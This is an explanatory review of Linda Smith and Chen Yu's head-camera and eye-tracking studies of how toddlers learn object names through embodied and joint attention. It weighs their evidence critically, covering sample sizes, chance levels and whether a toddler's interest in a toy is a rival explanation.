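# Linda B. Smith and Chen Yu on embodied attention and toddlers' word learning

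## The problem of what a word refers to, and why the child's own view matters

Linda B. Smith is a developmental psychologist at Indiana University. Chen Yu, a computer scientist by training, spent 16 years there before moving to the University of Texas at Austin, where he is a professor of psychology and computer science, according to UT Austin's page on Yu. They study how toddlers learn the names of objects. They put small cameras, and later eye trackers, on toddlers and their parents and record what each sees while they play with toys. They argue that toddlers use their bodies to do much of the focusing that attention requires. A child picks up one toy and bends over it, and for a few seconds hardly anything else is in view. Smith and Yu call this embodied attention, and they think it makes a word heard at that moment much easier to connect to the right object.

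Matching a word to the right thing seems hard in principle because a word could refer to any of several things in view, a problem called referential uncertainty. In *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers*, Yu and Smith (2012) give the example of a parent saying "train" when a toy train, a toy car, a ball and a cup are on the floor. An infant who knows none of the four names has no obvious way to tell which thing the parent means.

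The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the problem its best-known form in 1960. In his example, someone hears a stranger say "gavagai" while a rabbit hops past. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* retells the example and notes that the word might mean the rabbit, its ears or the grass under it. A child must work out both which object a parent means, such as the train or the ball, and what about that object the word refers to. Even when a train fills the child's whole view, the word could mean its wheels. Smith and Yu's recordings deal almost entirely with the choice between objects.

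### Three usual answers

One family of theories holds that children approach new words with expectations about their meanings. *Goldilocks Forgetting in Cross-Situational Learning* describes several that the psychologist Ellen Markman proposed: a new word names a whole object, it names something the child has no word for yet, and it extends to other things of the same kind, so "dog" covers other dogs but not the dog's bone. A child who already knows "ball" and "cup" can use the second expectation to rule out both objects when a parent says "train". An infant who knows no words cannot use it, and a child who always assumed that words name whole objects would never learn "wheel". Later theorists treated these expectations as tendencies rather than strict rules.

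Other psychologists propose that the child works out what the speaker has in mind. *Pragmatics and Social Cognition in Learning and Remembering Words* describes how the speaker's gaze, behaviour and line of sight offer evidence of this. Many experiments support this view, most of them with children who are already fairly good at language. In *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017) accept that two-year-olds use social cues well. They object that this skill develops gradually, while infants start learning object names around or before their first birthday.

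The remaining answer is cross-situational learning, in which the child works out a word's meaning by tracking which objects keep appearing when they hear it. Suppose a child hears "ball" with a ball and a cup in view, and an hour later hears "ball" with a ball and a car in view. Neither occasion alone shows which object the word refers to. Across both, the ball has appeared twice and the cup and the car once each, and the gap widens with more occasions. Smith and Yu did much to establish this idea. In their experiments, adults, and then infants of 12 and 14 months, learned pairings of new words and new objects from such counts alone.

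It is unclear whether infants can do this outside a laboratory. The successful experiments showed a few objects on a clean background, with only short gaps between namings, and Clerkin and colleagues note that small increases in difficulty are enough to make infants fail. They also cite experiments in which John Trueswell, Lila Gleitman and coworkers showed adults silent videos of parents naming objects for toddlers and asked them to guess the object. The adults guessed badly and did not improve by combining information from successive videos. A one-year-old seems unlikely to keep the tally in ordinary clutter if adults cannot.

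All three answers place the solution in the child's mind and take the clutter as given. Yu and Smith suspected that theorists had exaggerated the clutter. For decades researchers had filmed children with a camera on a tripod, which records the whole floor, while the child may see only part of it. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Contributions of head-mounted cameras to studying the visual environments of infants*, describe a guessing experiment that Yurovsky, Smith and Yu ran. Adults watched videos of parents naming objects, with a beep in place of each name, and guessed which object the parent meant. They were right much more often after a series of clips filmed from the child's head than after clips filmed from an observer's position. So at least some of the uncertainty in the older videos came from the camera's position.

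### What a head camera can and cannot record

A head camera is a small video camera worn on a band or hat, low on the forehead. It records the egocentric view, which is the scene as it appears from the wearer's head, but not where in that scene the eyes are pointing. A head-mounted eye tracker adds a second camera aimed at the eye. Software estimates the direction of gaze from the pupil and reflections on the cornea, then marks on the head camera's picture where the wearer is looking.

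A head camera shows which objects are candidates for a word, and an eye tracker shows which candidate the child looks at. In *The infant's view redefines the problem of referential uncertainty*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used eye trackers and found that infants who heard a toy's name often looked at just one toy, which was as likely to be the wrong toy as the right one.

The early studies had only head cameras, so their findings depend heavily on how closely a toddler's head follows the eyes. Yoshida and Smith (2008), in *What's in view for toddlers*, checked this with ten children aged 18 to 24 months. Each child sat at a table 120 cm wide with a sticker or a small toy at the left, the middle and the right. An experimenter pointed to one and encouraged the child to look at or reach for it. Two coders judged from the head camera which target the child was facing, and two others judged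 from a separate video of the child's face which way the eyes pointed. Head and eyes agreed in 7,923 of 9,107 frames, or 87%. The mismatches arose because the eyes moved first and the head followed, on average 412 milliseconds later.

That is good agreement for a coarse test with only three targets, spread from side to side. Yoshida and Smith also counted only frames from looks that stayed on one target for at least a third of a second, which excluded quick glances. Agreement was much lower for one child who sat very still throughout. The head also turns less far than the eyes when something is off to the side. In an experiment with 6- and 12-month-old infants that Smith and colleagues cite, the head fell short by under 5 degrees for targets within 30 degrees of straight ahead and by over 10 degrees for targets at 80 degrees.

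Much of this research happens at a small table because play there keeps most things near the middle of the child's view. Smith and colleagues later put eye trackers on children aged 13 to 24 months during six minutes of table play. Over 80% of their gaze fell in a central region covering 36% of the head camera's image. A head camera at a toy table therefore shows fairly well what a toddler has the chance to see and roughly what the toddler is looking at, but it is unreliable for detecting brief looks at a parent's face.

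### One toy close up

Yoshida and Smith then recorded five 18-month-olds, each playing with a parent who had a box of 16 toys. On average, about five toys were on the table at a time, but the child's camera had only 1.4 of them in view. Children could see the whole tabletop by sitting back, so the chair was not the reason. The child's own hands were on a toy in 51% of frames, and over 60% of the shifts to a new object came straight after the parent had handled that object.

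Five children is a very small sample, and nobody had yet recorded the parents' view for comparison. In *Not your mother's view* (2011), Smith, Yu and Pereira had ten children aged 17 to 19 months and their parents wear identical cameras while they played with three toys at a time, for six rounds of about a minute. The room, the table and everyone's smocks were white so that software could pick out the coloured toys and measure how much of each image they filled.

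In their later papers, Smith and Yu call an object visually dominant when it is large in the image and at least as large as all the others in view combined. The 2011 study used a stricter criterion, under which a toy dominated a frame only if it was at least twice the size of all the other toys in view combined.

| | Child's camera | Parent's camera |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image filled by toys | 15% | 5% |
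| Frames with no toy in view | 21% | 7% |
| Frames with one dominating toy | 30% | 8% |
| The same, leaving out frames with no toy | 38% | 9% |
| Changes of dominating toy per minute | 19.2 | 7.8 |

The parent's picture showed all three toys, small and steady, for most of the session. In the child's picture, one toy would grow until it hid the others, and another would replace it some seconds later. Adults' higher seating did not explain the difference. Half the parents sat on the floor, which put their eyes 44.5 cm from the centre of the table, compared with 43.2 cm for the toddlers, and their recordings looked just like those of the parents on chairs.

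Holding accounts for much of the difference. When a toy dominated the child's view, it was in the child's hands 54% of the time and in the parent's hands 23% of the time; otherwise it was on the table close by. Leaning forward tends to enlarge everything on the table, whereas a hand can bring a single toy closer. Toddlers also have short arms (23 cm from shoulder to wrist in this group, compared with 50 cm for the parents), so whatever they hold ends up near their eyes.

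The area a toy fills in a camera's image varies with the inverse square of its distance, as a calculated example shows (the figures are not measurements from a child). The average toy in Yu and Smith's 2012 study had a volume of 288 cubic centimetres. A cube of that volume has sides of 6.6 cm, so seen face-on it covers about 43.6 square centimetres. At distance *d*, a camera with a horizontal field of 70 degrees captures an area 2 × *d* × tan 35° wide and, with a 4:3 image, three quarters as high. At 43 cm, roughly the distance from a toddler's eye to the middle of the table, that area is about 60 by 45 cm and the toy fills 1.6% of it. At 20 cm, the area is about 28 by 21 cm and the toy fills 7.4%. Cutting the distance by a little more than half therefore makes the toy's area in the image nearly five times as large.

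If two more toys of the same size are 43 cm away, together they fill 3.2% of the image. The held toy fills 7.4%, so it passes the test of being twice as large as both combined. With three equal toys, one reaches this threshold at exactly half the distance of the other two. A toddler brings a toy close enough just by holding it, while an adult holding the same toy at the end of a 50 cm arm does not. Yu and Smith describe an object that fills even 5% of the image as very large.

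In the 2011 data, the one-object view seems common in toddlers but far from constant. By the strict test, no toy dominated in about six in ten of the frames that contained a toy. The setting also made this view more likely, because the child sat in a white room with three toys and little else to look at. And the recordings cannot show whether the parent or the child initiated these views, since a parent may have pushed the toy forward or named it just before the child picked it up. Smith, Yu and Pereira acknowledged all of this, and also that they had not yet linked large objects to any learning. The 2012 study provided that link by showing that toddlers learned names they heard while the named toy filled their view.

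### Mealtimes before the first birthday

Children know some words before they can handle toys in this way. Clerkin and colleagues, including Smith and Yu, gave head cameras to the families of eight infants aged 8.5 to 10.5 months and asked the parents to film whenever it suited them. From the recordings they took 147 mealtimes, about 8.5 hours in all. They counted anyone eating anywhere as a mealtime, along with cooking and clearing up. They sampled one image every five seconds, for a total of 5,775, and had four people name up to five objects in each.

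These scenes were cluttered, with eight different kinds of object in the typical image. That count is rough. It could be too high, because one coder's "mug" and another's "cup" counted as two kinds, or too low, because each coder could list at most five things per image. Still, the scenes were much more cluttered than a view in which one toy fills the frame. Clerkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that infants this young cannot yet hold an object steadily and keep acting on it.

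Infants may attend to fewer objects than a head camera records. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, showed 12-month-olds still images from other infants' head cameras, with an average of about 12 objects per image. In seven seconds the infants looked at about five of them and spent 58% of their looking time on a single one. However, they were watching a screen and could not reach for anything.

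A few kinds of object, though, appeared again and again in the mealtime images. The coders named 745 kinds, and more than three quarters of these appeared in 25 images or fewer. Seven kinds appeared in more than 1,000 images each and made up a third of everything the coders listed. Tables, shirts, chairs and bowls were among the most frequent. The 15 most common objects all have names that at least half of 16-month-olds understand, according to standard parent questionnaires. Clerkin and colleagues propose that infants come to know a few objects very well by sight, and that these become the most likely candidates for what a word refers to when infants hear it.

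The match between common objects and early words is consistent with that proposal but does not prove it, since parents presumably also talk more about cups than about fireplaces. The 2017 analysis covered only what was in view. A later analysis of 87 mealtimes, *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, also covered the names infants heard. Objects from 40 early-learned categories were again present at meal after meal, but people very rarely named them, and infants heard any given name while its object was present in very few of the meals.

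## The 2012 head-camera study: names are learned when one object fills the view

To find out whether one-object views help toddlers learn names, Yu and Smith tested toddlers after a session of toy play. Six parent-child pairs (dyads) took part. The toddlers were 17 to 20 months old and averaged 18.5 months. Another three would not wear the equipment. The nine toys were simple, single-coloured shapes with invented names such as "dax", so no child could know the names in advance.

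Before playing, each parent received a sheet with pictures of the toys and their names. The experimenters asked parents to use those names and said the aim was to see how they and their infants played with new toys. They did not ask parents to teach the names and did not mention a test. Parent and child then played in the same kind of set-up as in the 2011 study and went through the three sets of three toys twice.

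Parent and child both wore head cameras and sensors that tracked their head movements. Neither wore an eye tracker, and Yu and Smith list the lack of gaze data as a limitation. They think the head and eyes probably pointed the same way when one toy filled a steady view, but they could not check this.

After the play, an experimenter held out a tray with three of the toys, 40 cm apart, and asked "where is the dax?" Coders who did not know the right answer judged from video which toy the child looked at. Each name was tested twice, with two randomly chosen toys as the alternatives, and counted as learned only if the child picked the right toy both times. A child who guessed would have a one in nine chance of passing both trials, and so would get about one name out of nine. The infants learned 5.5 names on average, with a range of 3 to 8.

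Yu and Smith counted a toy as visually dominant if it was at least as large in the image as all the other toys combined and filled at least 5% of the image, or 3% by a looser standard. By the 5% standard, a toy was dominant in almost 40% of the infants' frames and 5% of the parents'. By the 3% standard, the figures were more than 60% for infants and 12% for parents. Individual infants ranged from 25% to 63% of frames by the stricter standard, but even the lowest infant was far above the highest parent, at 7%.

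### When a name was learned

A naming event is a stretch of parent speech that contains a toy's name, such as "look at the dax". The six parents produced 285 naming events, which lasted just under two seconds on average. Yu and Smith sorted these events by whether the child later passed the test for that name, then compared what the cameras and sensors recorded in the two groups.

| | Names the child learned | Names the child did not learn |
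|---|---|---|
| Naming events | 149 | 136 |
| Times the parent said each name | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Size of the named toy in the child's view | 6.28% | about 3.9% |
| Size of the named toy in the parent's view | 3.46% | 2.29% |
| When the named toy was larger than the others in the child's view | 3.2 s before naming to 0.9 s after | at no point |
| When the child held the named toy more than the others | 4.0 s before to 5.0 s after | 2.5 s before to 1.2 s after |

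When children failed to learn a toy's name, the toy was no larger in their view during naming than a randomly chosen toy at moments without naming. All six dyads showed the same difference between learned and unlearned names.

As in the 2011 study, a toy that dominated the child's view was more often in the child's hands (52% of the time) than in the parent's (20%). Children tended to be holding the toy when the parent named it, whether or not they later learned its name, but they had picked it up earlier and kept it longer when they did learn it. How much the parent held the toy was not reliably related to learning. The child's and parent's heads were also steadier while the parent said a name that the child later learned. Toddlers turn their heads far more than adults do, so holding a toy close does little good if the child's head keeps turning away from it.

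The toy also grew larger in the parent's view. Since it was on the child's side, the parent must have leaned towards it. The growth began 2.5 seconds before the parent named the toy, about 0.7 seconds later than in the child's view. Yu and Smith think this order suggests that the parent was following the child's interest, perhaps by watching the child's hands.

Parents said the unlearned names more often than the learned ones. Yu and Smith suggest that parents were using these names to draw the child towards toys the child was ignoring. If so, the toys with unlearned names were also the less interesting ones, which makes the main result harder to interpret.

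### Interest as a rival explanation

The 285 naming events come from only six children and 54 combinations of a child and a name. Every event for the same child and name gets the same test result. If a parent said "dax" five times and the child passed the test, all five count as successes, even if the child learned the name from only one of them. Yu and Smith point out that this adds noise and that they found a difference despite it. That is a fair answer to random error, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that something about the toy affected both how large it appeared on every occasion and the child's answer at the test.

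Smith and Yu checked one way that learning might have produced the large view, rather than the reverse. A child who learned a name early might have handled that toy differently afterwards. But the named toy looked about as large in the child's view in the first three rounds as in the last three.

The child's liking for a toy is harder to rule out as the explanation. A toddler who likes a toy picks it up, holds it close and may well remember its name, so the large image could be a side effect that contributes nothing to learning. Yu and Smith raise this objection themselves, and they agree that image size and holding are measures of interest and that children learn the names of things that interest them.

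They reply that interest must affect learning somehow, and may do so by giving the child a clear view of one toy. An interested child brings the toy close, which blocks the other toys from view for several seconds, so the child hears the name when there is only one object to link it to. They also allow that interest may help learning directly as well, and that handling the toy may make it more interesting.

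The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when an adult clears away everything except one toy, which the child does not much care for, and then names it. If the clean view is only a side effect of interest, clearing the view should not help the child learn the name. If interest helps learning by producing a clean view, it should help, and Yu and Smith suggest that therapists or teachers could use this method. They did not run the experiment, and they call their results "descriptive and correlational".

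Liking could also have affected the test, because children look at toys they like whatever name they hear. A child who knew no names and always looked at the favourite of the three toys on the tray would pass both trials for the favourite of all nine toys every time, and for the second favourite about 56% of the time. Such a child would be counted as having learned about two of the nine names, compared with one for pure guessing. The infants' score of 5.5 is well above that, so they had clearly learned something. But a few favourite toys could have passed without the child knowing their names, and children hold their favourite toys up close.

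### Twelve more toddlers and a stricter test

*A bottom-up view of toddler word learning* (Pereira, Smith and Yu, 2013) reports a similar study with twelve toddlers aged 16 to 25 months. The study used six clay toys of equal size, again three at a time, in four 90-second rounds. This time the child had to choose a toy from the tray when the experimenter said "Show me the habble!", and the experimenter kept looking into the child's eyes to avoid giving away the answer.

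The toddlers learned an average of 1.58 of the six names, compared with the 0.67 expected from guessing. That is 19 names across the group, about a third of which were probably lucky guesses, by simple arithmetic. The 2012 infants did much better, although their parents had said each name only about half as often. This may be because choosing a toy by hand is harder than looking at it.

The main result held up. When a parent said a name that the child later learned, the named toy was larger in the child's view than its competitors from 6 seconds before the naming until 5 seconds after. Toys with unlearned names were also larger, but only from 3 seconds before until 1 second after. In 2012, toys with unlearned names had shown no size advantage. The named toy was also closer to the middle of the picture when the child went on to learn the name.

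The finding about repetition reversed in this study, where parents said learned names more often than unlearned ones (11.0 times against 8.0). The 2012 result therefore gives little reason to think repetition is useless. The reversal slightly supports the main claim, because the link between size and learning appeared in both studies even though the pattern of naming differed.

Pereira and colleagues give two possible explanations for the long advantage in size. Binding a name to an object may take time, so the child may need a stable image before and after the word. Alternatively, the long view may only reflect how interested the child was. As in the 2012 study, the researchers did not control which toy was large at which moment, so the data fit both explanations.

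### Play at home

A white room with three toys makes it easy for one object to fill a toddler's view. Suanda, Barnhart and colleagues (2018), in *The Signal in the Noise*, recorded five toddlers aged 18 to 25 months in their own living rooms, each with their mother and a box of eight to ten ordinary toys. The recordings ran for 64 minutes and contained 335 naming events.

The named toy filled 5.18% of the child's view on average, and each of the others 1.42%. Part of that gap arose because many of the other toys were out of view and counted as zero. Among toys in view, the figures were 6.81% and 2.68%. These sizes are not quite comparable with the 2012 ones, because coders drew a rectangle around each toy, which included some background, while Yu and Smith's software counted only the toy's pixels. The coders also ignored everything outside the toy set, such as sofas and tables, so the real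 scene was more cluttered than they recorded.

The size of the largest toy in view depended much more on who was holding something than on whether the mother was naming a toy. The largest toy filled an average of 8.37% of the picture when only the child was holding something, 5.73% when only the mother was, and 2.72% when neither was. A toy's image more than doubled in size once the child took hold of it and shrank again when the child let go. The largest toy filled 7.43% of the picture during naming and 6.71% the rest of the time, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

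The one-object view therefore occurs at home, at least during play with toys. Suanda and colleagues did not test whether the toddlers learned any names, so their recordings cannot show whether the view helps learning at home.

### A clear view of the wrong toy

If toddlers often see one large object whether or not anyone is naming it, parents will sometimes name one object while another fills the child's view. Yu and colleagues scattered 24 toys on a carpet and used eye trackers to measure how often this happened with 36 infants, whose average age was 19 months. Each time a parent named a toy, they calculated how much of the three seconds from the start of the utterance the infant spent looking at that toy.

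The infants' looking times had two peaks of about equal height. In roughly a third of the naming events, they looked at the named toy for the whole three seconds, and in another third they never looked at it. Most theories would predict a spread of values or a single peak at one end. When the infants never looked at the named toy, they had usually spent most of the time looking at one other toy. The two peaks remained when the researchers shortened the window to half a second or lengthened it to five seconds, and they appeared in both halves of the session.

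Attending to the right toy a third of the time is far better than picking at random from 24, but much less reliable than the solution the 2012 study seemed to offer. The one object filling the infant's view may not be the one being named. The infant still has to distinguish the occasions when the name and object match from those when they don't, which requires the cross-situational learning that Smith and Yu had studied earlier. Yu and colleagues suggest that this mixture may even help, because a learner who sometimes attends to the wrong object does not settle on one answer too early.

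Gaze may be a poor guide to what infants think a word means, though. Parents reported that their children already knew 38% of the names they used, and the two peaks looked the same for known and unknown names. An infant who knows "car" but keeps looking at the rabbit when a parent says "car" presumably doesn't think the rabbit is a car, and may just be busy with the rabbit. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that parents' reports of vocabulary are imperfect, but if the reports are even roughly right, an infant looking at the wrong toy is not always linking the name to it, and may not be linking the name to anything.

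### When several toys take turns

Schroer and Yu (2023), in *Embodied attention resolves visual ambiguity to support infants' real-time word learning*, combined eye tracking with a test of word learning. Their 29 infants, aged 12 to 26 months, played with ten unfamiliar toys in a laboratory furnished like a home. Afterwards, each infant saw pairs of toys on a screen and heard "where's the…?" with one of the names, in two trials per name. A name counted as learned if the infant looked longer at the right toy on both trials, and as not learned if the infant looked longer at the wrong toy on both. The analysis left out names with one right and one wrong trial.

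Schroer and Yu examined the period from three seconds before each naming to three seconds after. They called a toy dominant if it filled at least 5% of the view and was twice as large as all the other toys in view. In 17% of naming events, only the named toy was ever dominant, and in 8%, only one other toy was. In 66%, which they call ambiguous, different toys were dominant at different points. In the rest, no toy was dominant.

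The 2012 result was not replicated. The size of the named toy did not reliably predict learning (p = 0.065), and neither did how long it was dominant. Moments when only the named toy was dominant made up 16% of the naming events for learned names and 17% for unlearned ones. If learning depended on a clear view, these moments should have been more common for learned names.

In the ambiguous moments, learning was associated with how much infants held and looked at the named toy. They held it 54% of the time when they later passed the test for its name and 35% when they failed. They looked at it 42% of the time when they passed and 29% when they failed. When only the named toy had been dominant, holding and looking made no difference. Schroer and Yu conclude that infants resolve a cluttered scene by acting on one of the objects.

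This conclusion is less secure than it sounds because the test results were close to chance. With two toys on the screen, an infant who guesses will get both trials right for about a quarter of the names and both wrong for another quarter. About 226 names had two usable trials, so guessing would produce about 57 learned names, 57 unlearned and 113 mixed. The actual counts were 66, 56 and about 104, so many of the "learned" names were probably not learned. Yet holding differed markedly between learned and unlearned names. Liking would explain that rather well, because an infant who likes a toy holds it during play and looks at it on a screen, whether or not the infant knows its name. The objection that the results reflect interest in the toys is therefore stronger here than it was in 2012, when the infants did much better than chance.

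### What bears on cause

To test whether an uncluttered view causes learning, researchers would have to control which names the child hears with one object in view and which the child hears amid clutter. None of the play studies did this, and larger samples or better eye trackers do not make up for it. With computational models trained on infants' recordings, researchers can change object size directly, but these models may not learn the way toddlers do.

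Goupil, Dautriche and colleagues (2024), in *Leader–follower dynamics during early social interactions matter for infant word learning*, proposed that when infants choose to look at an object, their attention is driven from within, and that they learn better when a caregiver responds by naming the object. They recorded 14-month-olds' brain activity with scalp electrodes while the infants played with new objects and their caregivers, then tested whether the infants remembered the names. This provides a measure of attention that does not depend on the object's size, which is needed to test the argument about interest. But infants choose to look at objects that interest them, so naming that follows their lead still does not separate the effect of the view from the effect of interest.

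Zhang and Yu controlled what infants saw by showing them head-camera images. These included four images for each of eleven toys, with the named toy large or small and in the middle or off to one side. Twenty-three 12-month-olds heard the toy's name halfway through each seven-second image, and another 26 saw the same images without any naming.

The infants were more likely to look at the named toy when it stood out in the picture. They also agreed most about where to look when the toy was large and central. In those images they spent 68% of their looking time on a single object, compared with 48% when the named toy was small and off to the side. The "small" toys still filled about 5% of the image, roughly the strict 2012 threshold, but the largest competitor filled about 7%. The images with large toys also contained fewer objects, about 10 or 11 compared with 14 or 15, so size was not the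 only difference.

Hearing the name made no measurable difference. In the last three seconds, infants who had heard it looked at the toy 37% of the time, and infants who had heard nothing looked at it 40%. At 12 months, what is in the picture affects where infants look, and a name does little to redirect them. This supports the first half of Yu and Smith's causal account, that the view guides attention. Zhang and Yu did not check whether the infants had learned any of the names, so the experiment did not test the second half, that attention at the right moment leads to a learned word.

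## How toddlers and parents share attention by watching hands

If hearing a name does little to redirect a 12-month-old's eyes, a parent who wants the child to connect the name with the right toy has to say it while the child is already looking at that toy. Joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing, makes this more likely. On the standard account, infants achieve joint attention through gaze following. They look at the parent's eyes or face, see where the parent is looking, and look there too.

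Infants can follow gaze very early, but only in simple settings. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, cite experiments in which newborns looked faster at a target that appeared to one side if a face had just glanced that way. The face was still and seen from the front, and the targets were just to the left or right. When there are more than two possible targets close together, two-year-olds fail completely if gaze direction is their only cue, and adults find it hard too.

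If one toy is 60 cm straight in front of a parent and another is 20 cm to its right, the parent turns their eyes about 18 degrees to look from one to the other. This moves the pupils three or four millimetres. To follow the parent's gaze, an infant across the table would have to notice that small movement while both heads were moving.

### Eye trackers on both partners

Yu and Smith put eye trackers on 17 infants, aged 11 to 15 months (average 13.5), and their parents. Another eight infants refused the equipment. Parent and infant sat across a small table, with the parent on the floor so that their eyes were at about the same height. They played as naturally as they could with two sets of three unfamiliar toys for two minutes each. Coders then noted, frame by frame, which toy each person was looking at or holding, and when each looked at the other's face.

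| | Infants | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the partner's face | 11.6% | 37.2% |
| Time spent looking at the toys | 62.1% | 47.9% |
| Looks at the partner's face per minute | 4.6 | 20.9 |
| Average length of a look | 2.1 s | 0.9 s |

Parents kept glancing at the toys and the child's face, while infants looked at one thing for longer. Even so, both were looking at the same toy 33% of the time. If each had divided their looks evenly among the three toys, regardless of where the other was looking, the figure would have been about 10% (62% of 48%, divided by three).

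Because parents glance away so often, Yu and Smith also used a looser measure. They joined stretches of shared looking separated by less than 0.3 seconds and kept those that lasted at least half a second. By this measure, parents and infants shared attention to a toy 42% of the time, in about seven bouts a minute that averaged 2.5 seconds. Infants were first to look at the toy in 46% of the longer bouts and parents in 54%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

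### Comparing two gaze records at different delays

Two people can look at the same toys in the same order without doing so at the same moment. To detect this, Yu and Smith used cross-recurrence, which means sliding one gaze record past the other and counting the matches at each delay. Here is a made-up example with eight half-second steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
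| Infant looks at | red | red | red | blue | blue | blue | green | green |
| Parent looks at | green | red | red | red | blue | blue | blue | green |

The two records match at five of eight steps, or 63%. All seven pairs match when we compare each of the infant's looks with the parent's look one step later, but only two of seven match when we use the parent's look one step earlier. The records match best when the parent's looks are compared at a delay of half a second, so in this example the parent is following the infant.

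The matches were far more frequent in the real recordings than when Yu and Smith paired infants at random with other infants' parents. In the real recordings, they peaked at around zero delay and fell off about equally in both directions, so neither partner consistently trailed the other. When one did follow, parents took 1.0 seconds on average to join the infant, and infants took 0.8 seconds to join the parent.

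### How hands show where someone is looking

Yu and Smith propose that infants share attention with their parents by watching hands. When a parent picks up a toy, the parent's eyes go to it just before the hand starts to move and stay on it while the hand travels. Once the hand holds the toy, the eyes mostly remain there to guide the fingers. An infant who looks at the toy in the parent's hand is therefore usually looking where the parent is looking, without having seen the parent's eyes. The hand moves later than the eyes, but it touches only one toy and stays there longer than a glance.

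The same applies in reverse when the infant picks something up. Such opportunities were common, since one or both partners were holding a toy 93% of the time. Infants tended to look at whatever they or their parent was holding, and parents did the same, but less strongly. The link between gaze and hands was stronger during joint attention than at other times. In the two seconds before an infant followed a parent's look to a toy, the parent was more likely than usual to be holding that toy, but the infant was not.

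A toy in someone's hand also moves, makes noises and gets closer, so infants may look at it for those reasons and not because they infer anything about the parent from the hand. That possibility is largely consistent with Yu and Smith's claim that two people can coordinate their looking quickly without either working out what the other has in mind. It matters more to psychologists who think joint attention requires both people to know that they are sharing it.

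### How much infants use the parent's face

The title of the 2013 paper is somewhat stronger than its data. Just before following a parent's look, infants looked at the parent's face more than usual, peaking at 27%, compared with 12% over the whole session. Yu and Smith conclude that gaze following could account for only a small proportion of cases. But 27% is the figure for the peak moment alone. Infants may glance at a face at different moments, so the share of cases with a glance at some point in the preceding seconds could be higher. Such glances were also frequent enough to matter, since infants made 4.6 a minute, while parents led roughly four bouts of shared attention to a toy in the same time.

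An infant who glances at a parent's face does not necessarily use the direction of the parent's eyes, since the parent may just have spoken. Parents probably did use the infant's gaze, because before following an infant they looked at the infant's face as much as 54% of the time, up from 37%.

In *Multiple Sensory-Motor Pathways Lead to Coordinated Visual Attention* (2016), Yu and Smith analysed 34 parent-toddler pairs, with toddlers aged about 12 and 18 months. Toddlers led 47% of the bouts at 12 months and 45% at 18 months. Yu and Smith argue that pairs reach joint attention by several routes, none of them essential, and that the importance of each route changes with age. In *Who Leads and Who Follows?* (2025), Perapoch Amadó, Phillips and colleagues cite Yu and Smith's work at these ages as showing that when toddlers followed a parent's attention, they did so by following gaze less than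 15% of the time. This figure is better evidence than the 27% peak because it concerns how toddlers followed, not just whether they had looked at a face.

Sharing attention through hands also affects how observers judge autistic children, who tend to look at faces less than other children do. Yurkovic, Lisandrelli and colleagues (2021), in *Using head-mounted eye tracking to examine visual and manual exploration*, recorded the toy play of children with and without autism. Oppenheimer (2026) reports in *Baby Geniuses*, an article in UT Austin's alumni magazine, that Yu has since worked on studies in which many autistic children shared attention well with their parents by following the parents' hands. Someone watching only for looks at the face would have missed this. Yu and Smith had already suggested in 2013 that therapies which teach children to look at faces and eyes may make the task harder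 than necessary. The worry is reasonable, but recordings of play cannot show which therapy works better.

### Longer looks when the parent looks too

Joint attention might help infants by keeping them interested for longer. Yu and Smith (2016), in *The Social Origins of Sustained Attention in One-Year-Old Human Infants*, tested this with 36 infants aged 11 to 13 months. They defined sustained attention as an unbroken look at one toy lasting at least three seconds. Parents looked at the same toy during 65% of these looks. The looks that parents joined lasted 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds for the rest.

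A long look gives the parent more time to join, which could produce that difference by itself. Yu and Smith therefore compared looks that the parent joined after about half a second with looks the parent joined after 2.3 seconds. The total lengths were similar, at 4.9 and 5.2 seconds. They take this as evidence against this explanation, although we would also expect similar lengths if the parent's look had no effect.

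The infants' behavior after the parent looked away is more telling. They kept looking at the toy for another 2.1 seconds if the shared look had been long and 1.0 seconds if it had been short. Yu and Smith compare this to a parent who steadies a child's bicycle and then lets go. But both partners may simply look longer at a more interesting toy, and a parent may also keep watching because the child is obviously absorbed. Yu and Smith call their findings correlational and suggest an experiment in which parents follow the infant's attention all the time or only when cued.

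Indiana University's press release *IU study finds infant attention span suffers when parents' eyes wander* (2016) went much further, warning that parents distracted by smartphones may raise children with shorter attention spans. The study had measured looks lasting a few seconds, not how children's attention developed. Some longer-term evidence came later from Suarez Rivera's dissertation *Joint Attention in Infancy* (2019), which Smith and Yu supervised. Children whose parents supported their sustained attention more at 16 months showed more sustained attention of their own at 24 months. This too is a correlation, and parents may find it easier to join children who concentrate easily.

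### Sustained attention and later vocabulary

If shared looking helps mainly by prolonging the infant's own look, the infant's sustained looking should predict word learning better than shared looking does. *The Role of Attention in Dyadic Social Interaction With Infants* calls this the sustained attention hypothesis. Yu, Smith and Sumarga Suanda tested it in 2019 with 26 nine-month-old infants, who played with their parents while both wore eye trackers. Parents later filled in a checklist of the words their infants understood at 12 and 15 months.

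They scored each infant by multiplying how often the parent named a toy by the share of naming time in which the infant was giving that toy sustained attention. They calculated a second score the same way for joint attention. The sustained-attention score accounted for 61% of the variation in vocabulary at 12 months, and the joint-attention score for 37%. Together, the two scores accounted for less than one percentage point more than sustained attention alone, but 25 points more than joint attention alone. At 15 months both predictions were weaker, but the pattern was the same.

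Joint attention predicted vocabulary, but it added almost nothing to the prediction once sustained attention was included. Long looks predicted vocabulary even when the parent was looking elsewhere, while shared looks shorter than three seconds did not. Those short shared looks made up only 7% of naming time, though, so they were unlikely to predict vocabulary in any case.

The size of the effect is also surprising. Neither the rate of naming nor the share of naming time with sustained attention reliably predicted vocabulary on its own, yet their product predicted it very well. The study included only 26 infants, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

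### When looking at the same toy counts as sharing it

Many psychologists would say that the 2019 study did not measure joint attention, because they think two people looking at the same object share attention only if they are aware of doing it together. Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Joint Attention*, applied both definitions to the same recordings of 39 British mothers and their 12-month-olds playing with toys.

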